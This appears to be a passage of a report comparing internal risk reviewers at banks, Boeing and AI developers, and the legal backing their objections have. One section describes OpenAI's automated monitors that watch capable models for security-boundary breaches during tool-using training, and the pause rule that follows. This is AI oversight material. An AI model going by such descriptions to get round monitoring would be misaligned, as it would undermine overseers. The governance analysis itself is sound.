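The bank's own models had already warned that rising interest rates could cut its future income by more than its limits allowed. In April 2022 managers changed an assumption about how long depositors would leave their money in the bank. This lowered the measured risk, although the bank still held the same bonds. No risk officer is recorded as having been overruled in this case, but a chief risk officer with enough standing might have refused to accept the new assumption.

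However, the vacancy cannot explain the whole failure, because the bank had bought most of the bonds in 2020 and 2021, when it had a chief risk officer. The Federal Reserve (2023) blamed the directors and managers first. It also blamed its own supervisors, who had not fully appreciated the bank's weaknesses as it grew and did too little about those they found. It noted similarities with 35 smaller banks that failed between 2009 and 2011, where managers had also pursued growth that their risk management could not support. The vacancy was probably as much a result of the directors' priorities as a cause of the losses.

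### JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office

JPMorgan Chase had a well-regarded central risk department in 2012, but its Chief Investment Office kept its risk staff close to the traders. The office invested about 350 billion dollars of surplus deposits, and that year it lost at least 6.2 billion dollars on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies repay their debts. The main account is the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), for which investigators collected nearly 90,000 documents.

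Peter Weiland was the office's most senior risk officer from 2008. Ina Drew, who ran the office, had hired him, and both he and the top traders reported to her. In 2009, after regulators objected, the bank had him report to its central chief risk officer instead, with only an indirect line to Drew. When asked whether this had made a practical difference, Weiland replied, "Not really." He still had a desk on the trading floor, and Drew still wrote his performance review in 2010. He told the investigators that enforcing the risk limits was not his job.

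Several managers believed Weiland was the office's chief risk officer, but the post was vacant throughout 2011. The man who filled it in January 2012 had never worked in risk management at JPMorgan. Drew had hired him twice for other roles, and he was the brother-in-law of the outgoing central chief risk officer.

The dispute that month concerned value-at-risk, an estimate of how much a bank could lose on a bad trading day. JPMorgan used a 95% version, so losses should have exceeded the figure on only about one day in twenty. On 16 January the office's trades pushed value-at-risk for the whole bank over its limit of $125 million, and the breach lasted four days. Under the bank's written rules, the business responsible had to start cutting its positions at once unless the reviewers who had set the limit granted an exception.

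The office asked for an exception, and on 23 January the chief executive, Jamie Dimon, and the new central chief risk officer, John Hogan, each approved a temporary limit of $140 million by email. Dimon told investigators that he could normally make such a decision in seconds, relying on his risk team's recommendation. The exception was meant to last until the office could adopt a new model that its own staff had developed. A trading manager had told the model's developer to "keep the pressure on" the colleagues who had to approve it.

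Those colleagues found mathematical and operational problems but approved the model on 30 January on the understanding that its developers would fix them. The developers never finished the fixes. The new model immediately halved the office's measured risk, from 132 million dollars to 66 million, and the traders kept buying. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found that during 2011 and 2012 the portfolio broke every risk limit the subcommittee examined, and that none of these breaches led anyone to analyse whether the trading was too risky.

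Advocates of embedded review expect reviewers who sit close to the work to understand it, and some of these did. The office's chief market risk officer in London could explain that each extra billion dollars of one position added about a million dollars to value-at-risk, but he still recommended waiting for the new model. In the invented example of 100 AI releases, he would be a reviewer who spotted the danger and gave way. *Senate Panel Says JPMorgan Misled Regulators and Investors Ignored Risks in Big Trades*, a summary by the American Bankruptcy Institute, mentions that in February 2012 a different risk gauge projected a loss of 6.3 billion dollars, which a key risk manager dismissed as "garbage".

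JPMorgan's internal inquiry found that the office's risk managers felt answerable first to the office's own leaders and did not feel able to take steps that risk managers elsewhere in the bank believed they could and should take. This comparison is unusually informative because both groups worked under the same chief executive and written policies. But the central risk department shares the blame. Hogan, who did not report to Drew, signed the exception that let the trading continue. On 20 March he, Drew and two other risk officers attended a meeting of the board's risk committee, and nobody told the directors about the losses or the broken limits.

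Drew left the bank in May 2012, and JPMorgan later paid American and British regulators about 920 million dollars in penalties.

### Goldman Sachs in 2006 and 2007

Goldman Sachs is the best-known example of internal control that worked before the financial crisis. Its traders did not have final authority over the value of their positions. Controllers in the finance department, who reported through it to the chief financial officer, David Viniar, checked the traders' prices against market evidence. The firm recorded gains and losses every day at those prices, so a trader could not keep a falling investment on the books at its original value.

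In December 2006 the daily figures showed that the mortgage business had lost money for ten days in a row, the journalist Joe Nocera reported in *The New York Times* in 2009. The sums were small for a firm of Goldman's size, but Viniar called a meeting on 14 December with the mortgage traders and risk staff, and they decided to reduce the firm's exposure to American home loans. During 2007 Goldman went further and bet that mortgage securities would fall. Other large firms still held similar securities at or near full value and later lost much more on them.

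Goldman's controllers supplied a figure that the traders could not adjust, and an executive outside the trading business had the standing to act on it, so nobody had to veto a trade. The decision was also easier because other investors were still willing to buy mortgage securities at the end of 2006. The traders could reduce their risk without abandoning a profitable business or admitting to a disaster. An AI company that decides against releasing a finished model may not be able to sell off its risk in this way.

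Goldman protected itself better than it protected its customers. In 2011, Senate investigators criticised the firm for selling mortgage securities to clients while betting against the same market. Goldman had paid 550 million dollars in 2010 to settle a civil fraud case over one of these securities.

### Eleven firms compared

Goldman may have had good controls or just good traders. Comparing several firms can help separate the two. In November 2007, while the crisis was still developing, supervisors from five countries questioned senior managers at 11 of the largest banks and securities firms. They published the results as the Senior Supervisors Group's *Observations on Risk Management Practices during the Recent Market Turbulence* (2008). The group did not name the firms, so the findings can be used to check whether Goldman's practices were associated with better results elsewhere, but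 not to confirm anything about Goldman.

Its findings on pricing fit the Goldman story well. Most of the firms' losses came from securities backed by risky American mortgages, particularly the layers that credit rating agencies had judged safest. The firms that did better had distrusted those ratings and built their own expertise to value the underlying loans. Once the crisis began, they were also more likely to sell a small part of a holding to find out what price it would fetch. The firms that did worse often kept valuing the safest-rated layers at or near full value, even as the underlying mortgages deteriorated.

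Early warnings were valuable because they left time to act. At some firms, managers raised concerns with senior executives as early as the summer of 2006, up to a year before the market seized up. Selling or insuring against losses was still affordable then. Other firms had the same discussion in 2007, when it was becoming too late to act. Layers of management sometimes delayed or distorted the information on its way up.

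The findings on independence give less support to the view that a separate unit is the solution. The supervisors reported that independence "was not cited as an issue" at the firms they visited. At the firms that avoided large losses, risk managers had independence and authority, but they also spoke often and directly with the heads of the trading businesses. Risk managers at the firms that struggled had less of this contact. This supports keeping reviewers close to the people they review.

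The comparison does not show that independence is useless. If none of the 11 firms had a serious problem with independence, it could not show what happens when independence is missing, just as inspectors cannot compare drug factories with and without a quality unit. Members of the Senior Supervisors Group said it was critical that risk managers have sufficient authority as well as independence. At some firms with larger losses, the risk department was formally independent, but nobody enforced the limits on the total size of holdings and the trading businesses freely exceeded them.

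In its covering letter to the international Financial Stability Forum, the Senior Supervisors Group acknowledged the study's weaknesses. Its members based their findings mainly on discussions with the firms and finished before the turmoil ended. When they judged each firm's management, they also already knew which firms had lost money. A lively argument between traders and risk managers may look like healthy debate at a profitable firm and disorder at one that has just lost billions.

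### Boeing's delegated reviewers

Boeing's safety reviewers were embedded in the company and had legal authority. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify that every new aircraft design is safe, but it has never employed enough engineers to check everything. It therefore authorises some of the manufacturer's own employees, who are still paid by the company, to examine designs and approve them on its behalf.

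For decades the FAA appointed many of these engineers individually, and they dealt with the agency directly. Under a newer system that Boeing adopted in 2009, the company chose the employees and managed them as a unit, and a small FAA office supervised it. About 1,500 Boeing employees had this authority before the crashes described below. Many worked under ordinary engineering managers, who had schedules to meet.

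The arrangement has strengths. An engineer who has spent twenty years on flight controls at Boeing knows things that few government inspectors could learn from documents. American airlines also had no major fatal crash from early 2009 to early 2025, while flying aircraft that manufacturers' employees had helped certify. Airlines, pilots and air traffic controllers deserve much of the credit, but the record makes it hard to argue that delegated review was generally reckless.

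In an internal Boeing survey in November 2016, before the 737 MAX crashes, 39% of the authorised employees who responded said they had perceived potential "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. A whistleblower gave the survey to the House of Representatives' transportation committee, which published the figures in its investigation of the 737 MAX. The survey measured perceptions, so it cannot show how many approvals the pressure changed. But if nearly three in ten reviewers are afraid to report pressure, the official number of complaints will be too low to rely on.

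The 737 MAX had new software, called MCAS, that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. It relied on a single sensor that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. In 2015 one of the authorised employees asked whether the system was vulnerable if that sensor failed. Boeing kept the design. Faulty readings set off the software on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, and the two crashes killed 346 people.

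The House committee's final report, published in September 2020, also described reviewers who kept quiet or helped the company. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and considered the result catastrophic. Authorised employees knew about the test, but the committee found no evidence that anyone told the FAA. In 2013 another authorised employee agreed to a plan to describe MCAS outside the company as an addition to an existing system. Boeing staff had noted that calling it a new function could mean more certification work and pilot training.

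A truly independent reviewer might also have been overruled. The committee found that FAA managers sided with Boeing and overruled several of the agency's own specialists, who wanted better protection for the MAX's rudder cables. The specialists had no financial tie to Boeing, but their managers had the final decision.

Congress responded in December 2020 with a law meant to protect the reviewers while leaving them inside the company. The FAA must now approve each person a manufacturer selects as a reviewer. Supervisors at companies that make large aircraft may not interfere with the reviewers' work, and the companies must report complaints of interference to the FAA. The law also protects the reviewers' right to speak directly to FAA staff. Boeing stopped having the heads of its aircraft programmes manage its reviewers.

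The early results were mixed. When the FAA surveyed 32 of the authorised employees in 2021, 35% reported problems such as pressure or obstacles to being open with the agency. The sample was small, and Boeing had only begun its changes. In February 2024 an expert panel ordered by Congress found that the new structure reduced the opportunities for interference and retaliation, but that managers could still retaliate through salaries and through the ranking that decided whom to lay off first. A company that embeds reviewers under a separate head but leaves their pay to someone else could face the same problem.

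In September 2025 the FAA proposed fines of 3.1 million dollars against Boeing for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. According to the agency, a Boeing employee outside the certification unit pressed a member of the unit to sign off a 737 MAX so that the company could meet its delivery schedule, even though the member had already decided that the aircraft did not meet the standards. The allegation suggests that the pressure outlasted the reforms, but also that a reviewer was willing to object and that the regulator heard about it. The proposed fines also covered hundreds of other violations, and they are small compared with the price of a single aircraft.

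The FAA still delegates some of its certification work to Boeing, and in June 2025 it renewed the company's authority for three years. The agency had stopped Boeing from issuing final safety certificates for individual 737 MAX aircraft in 2019 and for 787s in 2022. At the end of September 2025 it let the company start issuing some of them again, with Boeing and FAA inspectors taking alternate weeks. The FAA can then compare what its own inspectors find with what Boeing's find on similar aircraft, much as the back-checks in Gujarat tested pollution auditors.

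### How objections lost their force

Managers at HBOS, Silicon Valley Bank and JPMorgan carried on by changing the limit or the model. Risk officers find this harder to resist than an open override. They can refuse to approve a trade that breaks a limit, but they have much weaker grounds to object once a committee has raised the limit or a new model has put the trade well below it. The new model may also be better than the old one. JPMorgan's traders sincerely argued that the existing model overstated their risk, but the timing was suspicious because they were pressing for approval of the new one in the same weeks that they were over the limit.

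An AI company could face the same temptation if a model crossed a danger threshold shortly before launch. Someone would probably find a real flaw in the test, because most tests have some. A company can guard against this by using the existing test until the release decision is made and letting people outside the launch team decide when to replace it. Goldman's controllers had roughly this protection over prices, since traders could complain about a valuation but couldn't substitute their own.

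Formal reporting lines mattered less than their designers probably expected. Weiland's move to the central risk department changed little while Drew kept her influence over his career, and Boeing's reviewers were still open to pressure through their pay after the company moved them to a separate structure. Both cases suggest checking who decides a reviewer's pay and next job, as well as who the reviewer formally reports to. At HBOS, the only attraction of the group risk director post was the job it could lead to.

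### The missing successes

Official inquiries, like FDA warning letters, leave out the companies that avoided trouble. Suppose that 80 of 100 banks have weak risk departments and that this has no effect on which banks fail. If ten banks fail, investigators would probably find weak risk departments at about eight of them, and could plausibly blame those failures on that weakness. They would discover the mistake only by comparing the failed banks with the 90 survivors. The Senior Supervisors Group's study is valuable mainly because it included firms that had done well.

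Hindsight also makes a correct warning look more impressive. Large banks produce many risk figures, and plenty of alarming ones turn out to be wrong. Investigators look for the warning that came true, such as the risk measure that projected a $6.3 billion loss at JPMorgan, and have little reason to count those that didn't. A manager deciding in February 2012 whether to act on that projection had to consider both kinds.

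Successful objections also leave few traces, as with the bad batches that quality units reject. The public knows about the Goldman meeting largely because the rest of the industry lost so much money on the same securities.

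## What AI companies' written rules say about who can stop a release

Drug law and bank supervisors specify the powers an internal reviewer must have. AI companies mostly write these rules themselves, in documents they call safety frameworks or scaling policies, and can rewrite them. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an early comparison of three developers' policies, found that all three set conditions for halting development or deployment if safeguards fell short. The developers were vaguer about enforcement, saying only that they intended to explore oversight by boards or outside parties.

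AI companies' written rules give people three kinds of power over a release. An adviser makes a recommendation that others may disregard. A signatory has to agree before the release can go ahead. A board with a power of reversal can undo someone else's decision. If none of them reviews the model, its release is blocked only when a signatory's agreement is required.

### OpenAI's advisers and the person they advise

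OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group consists of leaders from different parts of the company. Under the Preparedness Framework of April 2025, its recommendations go to "OpenAI Leadership", which means one person, the chief executive or a delegate. That person appoints the group's members and chair and makes every final deployment decision, including whether to accept any remaining risk.

OpenAI's leadership can also act without the group, which has no power to "filibuster", or block a decision by prolonging debate. The group therefore can't stop a release just by withholding approval, as a reviewer in a drug factory can by not signing.

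The group is not an independent unit in the sense used here, because the framework doesn't stop a manager from joining it while running a product it reviews. Members serve for one year, and leadership may reappoint them. OpenAI wants a mix of experience and fresh perspectives, which is sensible, but a member who opposes a launch may later need approval from an executive involved in it to stay in the group.

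The group does have some authority of its own. It approves the threat models, which describe how a model could lead to severe harm. It can ask for deeper investigation of a model, such as laboratory studies or tests by outside experts, and can seek independent opinions on the evidence. When it is unclear whether the framework covers a model, the group makes the final decision. This makes it harder for managers to avoid a review by calling a change minor, as Wittman's managers did with their tablets, but only if someone notices the unclear case and refers it to the group.

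If OpenAI fine-tunes or compresses a model that it has already judged to be below the danger thresholds, the new version ordinarily needs no additional safety measures unless there is reason to expect a significant gain in ability. Fortune (2025) reported that Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, criticised the 2025 framework for no longer requiring safety tests of fine-tuned models. Adler accused OpenAI of "quietly reducing its safety commitments", but was happy overall that it had updated the document.

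### What an override would cost

Suppose a new OpenAI model could help a novice make a known biological weapon. This would put it at "High", the lower of the two danger thresholds in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The Safety Advisory Group finds that users can get around the model's safeguards too easily and recommends another month of work. It might also suggest releasing the model only to vetted laboratories in the meantime, since its recommendations are supposed to be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

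The chief executive can accept this advice or release the model to everyone. The company has committed not to deploy a High model until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, so the model stays unreleased by default. But the chief executive also decides whether the safeguards meet that standard.

If the chief executive overrode the group, there would be some record of it. OpenAI has to document the group's decision and reasoning. Any employee may ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive information, so staff could learn of the override. For a major deployment, the company also publishes its reasons for going ahead, but it may redact or summarise them and has not promised to publish the group's recommendation.

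The framework does not require anyone to tell the directors about the override. The board's Safety and Security Committee can demand reports, and the board can reverse the decision, but the directors would first need to know about the disagreement. By contrast, the OCC's standards for large American banks require the risk function to report such disagreements.

### What OpenAI changed between 2023 and 2025

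The filibuster clause in the 2025 framework was already in the first version, which OpenAI (2023) labelled a beta. That version also gave leadership the final decision. The revisions mainly changed the checks on that decision.

| | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Appointing the advisers | Leadership, in consultation with the board | Leadership |
| Informing the board | Documents sent without the board having to ask, and a monthly report on risks | The board's committee has "visibility into processes" and can require reports |
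| Condition for release | A risk score of "medium" or lower once safeguards are in place | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm |
| Outside checks | Independent audits of evaluations, at intervals set by the advisers or on request | Outside testing if OpenAI thinks a release warrants it and suitable testers are available |
| Informing employees | Reports and decisions visible inside the company, with redactions | A summary on request |
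| Safety drills | At least one a year recommended | A lower priority |

The board's access to information weakened most. The 2023 text required the chair of the Safety Advisory Group to send each case to the directors and leadership at the same time, so the board would have seen the advice before the chief executive acted on it or soon after. Under the 2025 text, the directors may have to ask for that advice.

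The change in the condition for release is harder to judge. Fortune described the earlier rule as a promise not to release any model that presented more than a medium risk, and reported that experts were split over the new version. The old method was to rerun the ability tests on a model with its safeguards switched on. OpenAI explained in its change log that this was flawed, because a model that refuses the questions may look safe even if a determined user could get the answers another way. Assessing each safeguard separately is probably better science. However, employees who disagree with a release now have to argue that a safeguard is insufficient, whereas in 2023 they could point to a score above the limit.

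OpenAI also played down safety drills, an unusual feature of the 2023 version. That version proposed practising for emergencies and testing the company's responses against "the pressures of our business or our culture". OpenAI said it was shifting its attention to continuous red-teaming, which tests models and safeguards but gives managers no practice in accepting a refusal to approve a release.

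The older document also assigned more work to a named group, the Preparedness team, which ran the evaluations, wrote the monthly report, and could ask for an urgent review if a severe risk developed quickly. The 2025 version does not name a team for most of these tasks. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI disbanded the team in July 2026, which the company disputes.

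### The Safety and Security Committee

Between the two versions, OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) announced that the Safety and Security Committee would become an independent oversight committee of the board, chaired by Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University. Company leadership would brief the committee on the safety evaluations for major releases. Together with the full board, the committee would have the authority to delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns.

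The power to delay a release, if the board can use it before launch, is more useful than the framework's power to "reverse a decision". A reversal after launch means taking a product away from paying customers, which would make directors slower to act, as in Aghion and Tirole's model. It also cannot undo any dangerous help the AI has already given.

Company leadership briefs the committee, and may also be the party that wants to launch. But OpenAI also promised the committee regular contact with representatives of the safety and security teams, so reviewers can reach the directors without relying entirely on the chief executive. This is weaker than the private access to the board that the Basel principles give a bank's chief risk officer.

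The committee's influence over the rules themselves is less clear. In 2024 OpenAI said the committee would approve an integrated safety framework with defined criteria for launches. Under the 2025 Preparedness Framework, however, the Safety Advisory Group recommends changes to the framework and leadership decides, so the leaders whose decisions it is meant to constrain can also amend it. The committee's authority now rests partly on commitments OpenAI made to state attorneys general, which carry more weight than a company announcement.

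### Who is legally responsible at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how the company meets its legal duties in California and the European Union. It covers smaller disasters than the Preparedness Framework, starting at more than 50 deaths or a billion dollars of damage from a single incident. If a model's remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, OpenAI will not deploy it without further safeguards. If the risk is acceptable, the company has to document why, along with the foreseeable circumstances that would invalidate that justification.

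Section 6 of the document makes two companies responsible for managing risk and names no individuals. OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for complying with the Californian law, and OpenAI Ireland Limited for complying with the EU's code of practice. The Irish company's directors oversee systemic risk for EU purposes. The section refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for details of who decides on a deployment, and the framework gives that decision to the chief executive.

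The document gives the Irish directors "oversight" but does not describe a power to refuse a release in Europe. Even if they had that power, a parent company can normally replace a subsidiary's directors. Still, a regulator would have a specific company to hold responsible and written reasons to examine.

The newer document handles changes to the rules better. OpenAI must present material updates to the Safety and Security Committee and the Irish directors, and publish the updates with its reasons within 30 days. The Safety Advisory Group and the head of preparedness are among those who may propose changes. The company's lawyers oversee the process, which suits a document about legal compliance, but the safety staff have no veto over changes that weaken the rules.

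### The Critical threshold and the promised rewrite

The strictest rule in the Preparedness Framework applies to development, before anyone proposes a release. If a model reaches "Critical", the higher danger threshold, OpenAI must stop developing it further until the company has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. A commentary on the 2025 version, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, pointed out that the company had not yet specified them. OpenAI wrote at the time that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that threshold.

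On 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, a model it had not yet released. It paused internal activities involving Astra that did not yet meet new, stricter security requirements. Fortune (2026) called the wider slowdown that month the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its AI development over safety concerns.

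A strict reader of the framework would have expected OpenAI to stop all development of Astra until it had a finished standard. OpenAI instead continued the work that met its new controls. This was defensible because it had not yet concluded that Astra was at the Critical level, and it was writing the controls as it went. But the episode shows how much discretion even a firm-sounding rule leaves to the people who apply it. The August announcements do not identify who made these decisions or mention the Safety Advisory Group.

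OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a much stricter default for suspected security breaches. Automated monitors watch the company's most capable models during training and testing that involve tools. If a monitor detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. Unless the teams can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm was false, they are "expected to pause the activity".

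Under this rule, work stops when there is doubt, and researchers close to the model share responsibility for stopping it. This combines a default like the drug factory's with some of the knowledge that advocates of embedded review value. The rule is also much easier to accept than a veto over release, because pausing one training run for an hour is far less disruptive than missing a launch, and "expected to" leaves some room for exceptions.

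OpenAI said in the same announcement that it would "evolve" the Preparedness Framework, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that a rewrite was under way. On 28 September, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. It was still working on a framework to put this into practice. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, still assesses models by the 2025 framework's categories and thresholds, so the rules that give the chief executive the final decision appear to still be in use.

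### Anthropic's two decision-makers

Anthropic has come closer to requiring a second person's approval. Under the May 2025 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer jointly decide whether a model has crossed a danger threshold and whether its safeguards are good enough. The officer's duties include approving decisions to train or deploy a model. On a plain reading, the chief executive cannot go ahead if the officer refuses.

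If both want to proceed, they must first share their decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, along with the evidence and any feedback from experts. The Trust's members have no financial stake in Anthropic and can choose a majority of the company's directors, though a large enough majority of shareholders can change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Neither the board nor the Trust has to approve the release, but the directors receive the material in time to object. OpenAI's 2025 framework contains no equivalent step.

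The officer works for the company, and in October 2024 Anthropic gave the post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. A founder is hard to push aside, unlike HBOS's risk directors. But a founder also owns shares and helps build the AI models under review, and in Landier and colleagues' model, such a stake makes a reviewer less independent.

Anthropic's policy has also become less strict about pausing. In 2023 the company committed to pausing the training of more powerful models whenever its safety procedures could not keep up with them. Under Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, Anthropic no longer promises to do this regardless of what its rivals do. According to *TIME*, the company now commits to delaying development if its leaders think both that it is ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. Kaplan told the magazine that it would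 not help anyone if Anthropic stopped while others carried on.

The argument has some force, since a pause by the most careful developer could let the least careful take the lead. It also means that the people deciding whether to pause must judge how far ahead their company is, which has nothing to do with whether the model is safe. A reviewer can still object under the new policy but has lost a rule to cite. However, the new policy requires regular public reports on risk, with outside review in some cases. These reports could make overriding a reviewer more embarrassing, but they do not by themselves stop a release.

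### Google DeepMind's councils

The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework allows general release of a model that has reached a critical capability level (its term for a danger threshold) only after an "appropriate corporate governance body" has found the safety case adequate. Its examples of such bodies are DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust & Safety Compliance Council. In September 2025 the company extended these reviews to some large-scale uses of models inside Google.

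On paper, this is the same default as in a drug factory. The weakness is who sits on the councils. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, leads the AGI Safety Council, and the company's chief operating officer co-chairs the Responsibility and Safety Council. Senior people can enforce a refusal, but they are also responsible for the company's commercial success. The framework does not specify who appoints the members, how they vote, or whether Google's chief executive can overrule them. The approval requirement may therefore be a real obstacle, or it may be a formality for executives who already want the release.

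### Microsoft, Meta and xAI

Under Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework of February 2025, the executive officers in charge of the company's AI governance programme, or their delegates, must make the final decision before a model is released. The staff who assess the model only advise them. Their recommendation has to argue that safeguards have reduced the model's risk to low or medium, that its benefits outweigh the remaining risk, and that the company can deploy it securely. Microsoft also promises to pause development and deployment if it finds a risk that it cannot sufficiently reduce.

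Meta's Frontier AI Framework, from the same month, requires the company to stop development if a model's risk is critical and not to release the model if the risk is high. Product and research teams review the risk assessment, with other specialists as needed. A leadership team then asks for more tests, requires more safeguards or approves the release. This is the clearest example of embedded review among the six companies because the teams that build the model help review it.

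xAI's Risk Management Framework of August 2025 relies more on numbers. It sets limits for particular tests, such as how often a model may answer dangerous questions about biology, and assigns risks to designated "risk owners". A numerical limit is harder to argue with than a judgement that safeguards are sufficient. But the document does not establish who decides on a release when a model misses the limit, or whether a risk owner could refuse.

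### The seven features on paper

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind publish enough to be compared on the features that mattered in drug factories and banks. The entries describe OpenAI's April 2025 framework and its committee's powers from 2024, Anthropic's May 2025 policy, and Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework.

| Feature | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final decision | Chief executive or delegate | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer together | A governance council, for models past a danger threshold |
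| Default if the reviewer does nothing | Leadership can proceed | Release waits for the officer | Release waits for the council |
| Appointment, pay and removal | Leadership appoints the advisers; no rule on pay | No protection specified | No protection specified |
| Line to the board | Committee receives briefings and can demand reports | Board and Trust see the decision before it takes effect | None specified |
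| Access to evidence | Both main reports, and the right to ask for more tests | Reports on abilities and safeguards | The safety case |
| Staff and time | Leadership provides resources; no minimum | Officer oversees resources; no minimum | No minimum |
| Outside penalty for an override | None in the framework | None in the policy | None in the framework |

The third row is the weakest for all three companies. None of the documents protects a reviewer's pay or requires directors to approve a reviewer's dismissal. They also set no minimum period for review, so a company could comply with all three and still give its reviewers a weekend to read several hundred pages.

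The last row follows from companies writing these rules for themselves, since a company cannot easily punish itself. Some laws and outside agreements impose penalties, and resident evaluators now observe part of the work at Anthropic and OpenAI.

### Why chief executives keep the last word

OpenAI's framework doesn't explain why leadership can decide without the Safety Advisory Group, though the word "filibuster" suggests a fear of delay. People usually defend such clauses by arguing that one identifiable person should answer for such an important decision. Committee members can blame one another, while a board can dismiss a chief executive who releases a dangerous model. The chief executive also sees considerations that a safety reviewer may not, such as the need to get a security tool to defenders before attackers have something similar.

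The other argument is that a company sometimes has to act quickly. If it learns on a Sunday night that criminals have found a way round a model's safeguards, it can't wait for an advisory group to meet. A reviewer who could block any decision by staying silent could also stop the company from fixing a fault.

Directors can hold a chief executive to account only for what they know about, and at JPMorgan's March 2012 meeting nobody told the directors about the broken limits. Requiring the chief executive to report every override to the board, with the reviewers' objection attached, would keep one person responsible and let the board hold that person to account. OpenAI came closer to this in 2023, when the advisers' recommendations went to the directors automatically.

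The need to act quickly justifies a narrower power than OpenAI's leadership has. Emergencies usually call for restricting, withdrawing or repairing a model. A company could let the chief executive do any of these alone and still require a second person's approval to release a more capable model. OpenAI's framework already has a fast-track procedure for urgent reviews by the Safety Advisory Group, which weakens the case for bypassing the group. A launch that can't wait a few days for the group's review is probably urgent for commercial reasons.

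Supporters of the present arrangement could reasonably answer that a second signature adds little if the chief executive chooses who signs, and that a stubborn signer could block safe and useful models. An appeal to the board would help more with a stubborn signer than with one chosen by the chief executive. These documents record what companies have promised and are not evidence of what they do.

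## Laws and outside evaluators that bear on AI releases

If managers at a drug factory ship a batch that its quality unit has refused, the FDA can seize the product or block it at the border. Safety reviewers at AI companies have much less outside backing. The European Union, California and New York all regulate how developers manage catastrophic risks, but none requires a company to give anyone the power to stop a release. The clearest outside backing for such a power comes from commitments OpenAI made to two state attorneys general in 2025. In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI also agreed to let outside evaluators work on their premises, though these evaluators cannot halt anything.

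### The European code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, such as help with biological weapons or a loss of human control over a model. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the whole code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

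That chapter divides responsibility much as banks do with their three lines of defence. Some executives are responsible for managing the risks. Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors this work, and must not also run research, product development or any other core business that may produce the risk. A board committee or an independent council oversees the whole process, and an internal auditor or similar party checks that it works. Under the code, a company that assigns all these jobs is presumed to have allocated responsibility properly.

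Someone in Jared Kaplan's position would be barred from the monitoring job, because he was Anthropic's chief science officer when he became its Responsible Scaling Officer. But a company can comply by giving that job to a different executive, without changing who decides on releases.

Senior management must also make sure that the people with these jobs have enough staff, money, information and computing power, though the code sets no minimum. The company should give its risk assessors enough independence, and suitable incentives, to judge risks without bias. It must not retaliate against workers who report systemic risks to the authorities. The code doesn't require directors to approve a reviewer's pay or dismissal, though American supervisors require this for the largest banks.

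A signatory to the code may go ahead with a model only if it has itself determined that the risks are acceptable. The code does not name anyone inside the company who must agree. The company must normally send the Commission's AI Office a report on the model by the day the model goes on sale, though in some cases it can send the full version up to 15 business days later. The company doesn't have to wait for a reply.

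Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. It can also ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and fine a developer that refuses. Overriding a safety reviewer's objection is not in itself an offence, but the reviewer can warn the chief executive that the Commission may later read the objection and ask why the company ignored it.

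### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, applies its strictest rules to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework that describes how they assess catastrophic risks, how they review those assessments when deciding on a release, and how internal governance ensures that staff follow the process. With every new frontier model, they must publish a summary of the risk assessments and explain how far outside evaluators took part. They must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if the incident puts lives in imminent danger.

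The Act lets a company choose who decides on releases but requires a large developer to follow its own framework. The attorney general can seek up to a million dollars for each violation. If a company's framework requires the safety officer's signature before a release, launching without it would break the law. The same launch would be lawful at a company whose framework lets the chief executive decide alone.

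This gives legal force to a veto that a company has chosen to create, but it also gives companies a reason to promise little in the document the state can enforce. OpenAI, for instance, says its Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond current legal requirements, but does not say this about its Frontier Governance Framework.

The Act's protection for staff may help reviewers more than its fines do. It covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Because the protection depends on the employee's work, not the reporting line, it applies to embedded safety engineers as well as members of an independent unit. It may not cover an ordinary product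 engineer who finds the same danger.

Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel and share the reports with their officers and directors at least once a quarter. That gives reviewers a legally guaranteed route to the board, but a report could easily arrive after the launch it concerned.

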